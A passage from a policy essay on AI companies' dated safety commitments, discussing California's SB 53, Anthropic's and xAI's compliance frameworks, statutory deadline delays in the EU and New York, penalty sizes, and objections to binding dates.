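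California's law has useful details for anyone drafting a dated promise. A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is complying with its framework, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that redacts part of a required document generally has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic's roadmap has only a general note about redactions.

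None of these rules requires a company to set a date for any particular safeguard. In California, a date becomes enforceable if a company puts it in its legal framework, but probably not if it appears only on a separate web page. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their demanding promises out of the framework.

Anthropic seems to have done this. On 19 December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its scaling policy, to satisfy SB 53. Wu (2025) reports in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that the company had supported the law and said it would ensure that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Gallagher finds the compliance document much thinner than the scaling policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. Two months after publishing the framework, Anthropic dropped the scaling policy's general promise to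 pause.

There is an innocent explanation. Anthropic did publish the change to its scaling policy, and a company's lawyers will want a short, cautious document when each broken promise could lead to a lawsuit. But as a result, the company's most detailed commitments are voluntary and its legal ones are vague. Gallagher adds that an auditor who checked the company against the compliance framework would probably pass it, because the framework is so easy to follow. Outside audits are therefore of little use unless the commitments are demanding.

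xAI took a different route. xAI (2025) included its limit on lying in the framework it wrote for SB 53, dated 30 December 2025, so for about six months California could arguably have fined the company for breaking it. The drafting was weak, though. The company described its thresholds as ones it "may utilize", and twice said it planned to add more without giving a date. SB 53 allowed xAI to drop the limit in June 2026 but required a published justification for any material change. If xAI gave one, it must have done so outside the new framework.

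The American fines are also tiny for companies of this size. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's revenue was approaching a rate of $20 billion a year. At that rate, it would earn California's maximum fine for one violation in less than half an hour. The EU's 3 percent would be about $600 million. New York's original law had maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but lawmakers cut both by 90 percent before the law took effect.

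*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends California's light approach as a way to gather evidence. Legislating too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose enough for the state to write better rules later. This is a sensible way to begin, but it works only if the state eventually uses the evidence.

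California may be about to do so. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, recommends that the state set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and gain the power to order a shutdown. Two recently signed laws would help provide outside judges. One creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The recommendations are not yet law. In March the White House proposed overriding state AI laws without adding any federal requirement for safety frameworks, and SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict.

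### Statutory dates move too

The EU's AI Act shows that lawmakers can postpone a deadline even after writing it into law. Its rules for "high-risk" AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products (Leaseurope, 2026). The change appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) calls this "the very last minute".

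The delay had a decent reason. Businesses worried that the technical standards and guidelines they needed weren't ready, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. But a company that had spent money to be ready by August gained little over one that had waited, so more companies may wait next time.

New York also moved its date. The RAISE Act was to take effect 90 days after becoming law, but an amendment changed this to 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

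Legislatures still have one advantage over companies, because they can't move a deadline as easily as a company, which can do it with a log entry. To move its deadline, the EU needed a proposal from the Commission, votes in Parliament and the agreement of national governments, and everyone could see the old and new dates.

### Objections to binding dates

Companies may respond to strict dates by promising less. Anthropic's thin compliance framework suggests they will, and governments set their target for helping slum dwellers so low that they met it ten years early. One remedy is to punish silence and false reports more than missed goals. New York will charge developers $1,000 a day for failing to file their disclosure statement. A similar daily charge, preferably much larger, could apply to a company that doesn't report after a deadline whether it met its goal. A company could then admit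 missing an ambitious goal without paying anything.

Outsiders can also judge how ambitious a promise is by comparing it with competitors' promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent. A company that adopted the best practice from any of the twelve on every point would have scored 54 percent. It is hard to argue that a promise is unrealistic when another company has already made it. However, the scores measure only what companies write down, not what they do.

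Deadlines can also rush evaluations, as they did with American drug reviews and probably with Anthropic's three-month tests. It helps to apply the deadline to publishing results, including a list of unfinished tests, and to delay the release until the tests are complete. A company losing money on an unreleased model will still want its testers to hurry, but the outside judge can use the published results to check the quality of the tests as well as whether the company met the deadline.

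The objection that dates pull people away from better work is sometimes correct, and Anthropic's research prototype may be an example. A good clause lets a company switch to better work if it justifies the change. It should not let the company drop safety work for a product launch and cite "priorities" as the reason.

Competition is the hardest problem. In the monitoring example, the company loses three months while its rivals may lose none. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard their scaling policies when these became inconvenient, because their investors wouldn't tolerate the cost. Gallagher, who cites both, concludes that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone.

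An exception for when rivals are careless can undo the promise completely. If company A may drop a safeguard because company B lacks it, and B may go without it because A has dropped it, both can end up without the safeguard while following their written policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives a similar warning about companies that measure their risk relative to competitors. If a company insists on an exception, the outside judge should have to confirm the facts about the rival before the company can use it.

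Most of the rules above don't slow a company down, however. Stating a baseline, keeping old wording and publishing a verdict give competitors almost no advantage, so companies can reasonably adopt these rules alone. Holding back a model does slow a company down, so the case for a law that binds every developer is much stronger there than the case for relying on one company to hold back voluntarily.

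### When no date is better

A dated commitment is the wrong kind for a safeguard that people already need. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon today, a promise to install filters by June amounts to permission to run it without them until then. The company should instead promise not to offer the model without filters.

A date also helps little when nobody could tell whether the commitment had been met. OpenAI promised to solve alignment by July 2027 but never settled what would count as a solution or who would decide. It could have set a date for a smaller step, such as publishing the evidence it would accept and naming the judges. When a safeguard depends on a technical standard that doesn't exist yet, it is better to set a deadline for the standard and make the safeguard due a fixed time afterwards.

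A company that wants to stay free to move a date should leave it out and describe the work instead, since other people plan around deadlines. A government may delay a new rule, or a customer may accept a risk for a few months, because they expect a safeguard in January. If the company never regarded January as binding, both would have been better off without the date.
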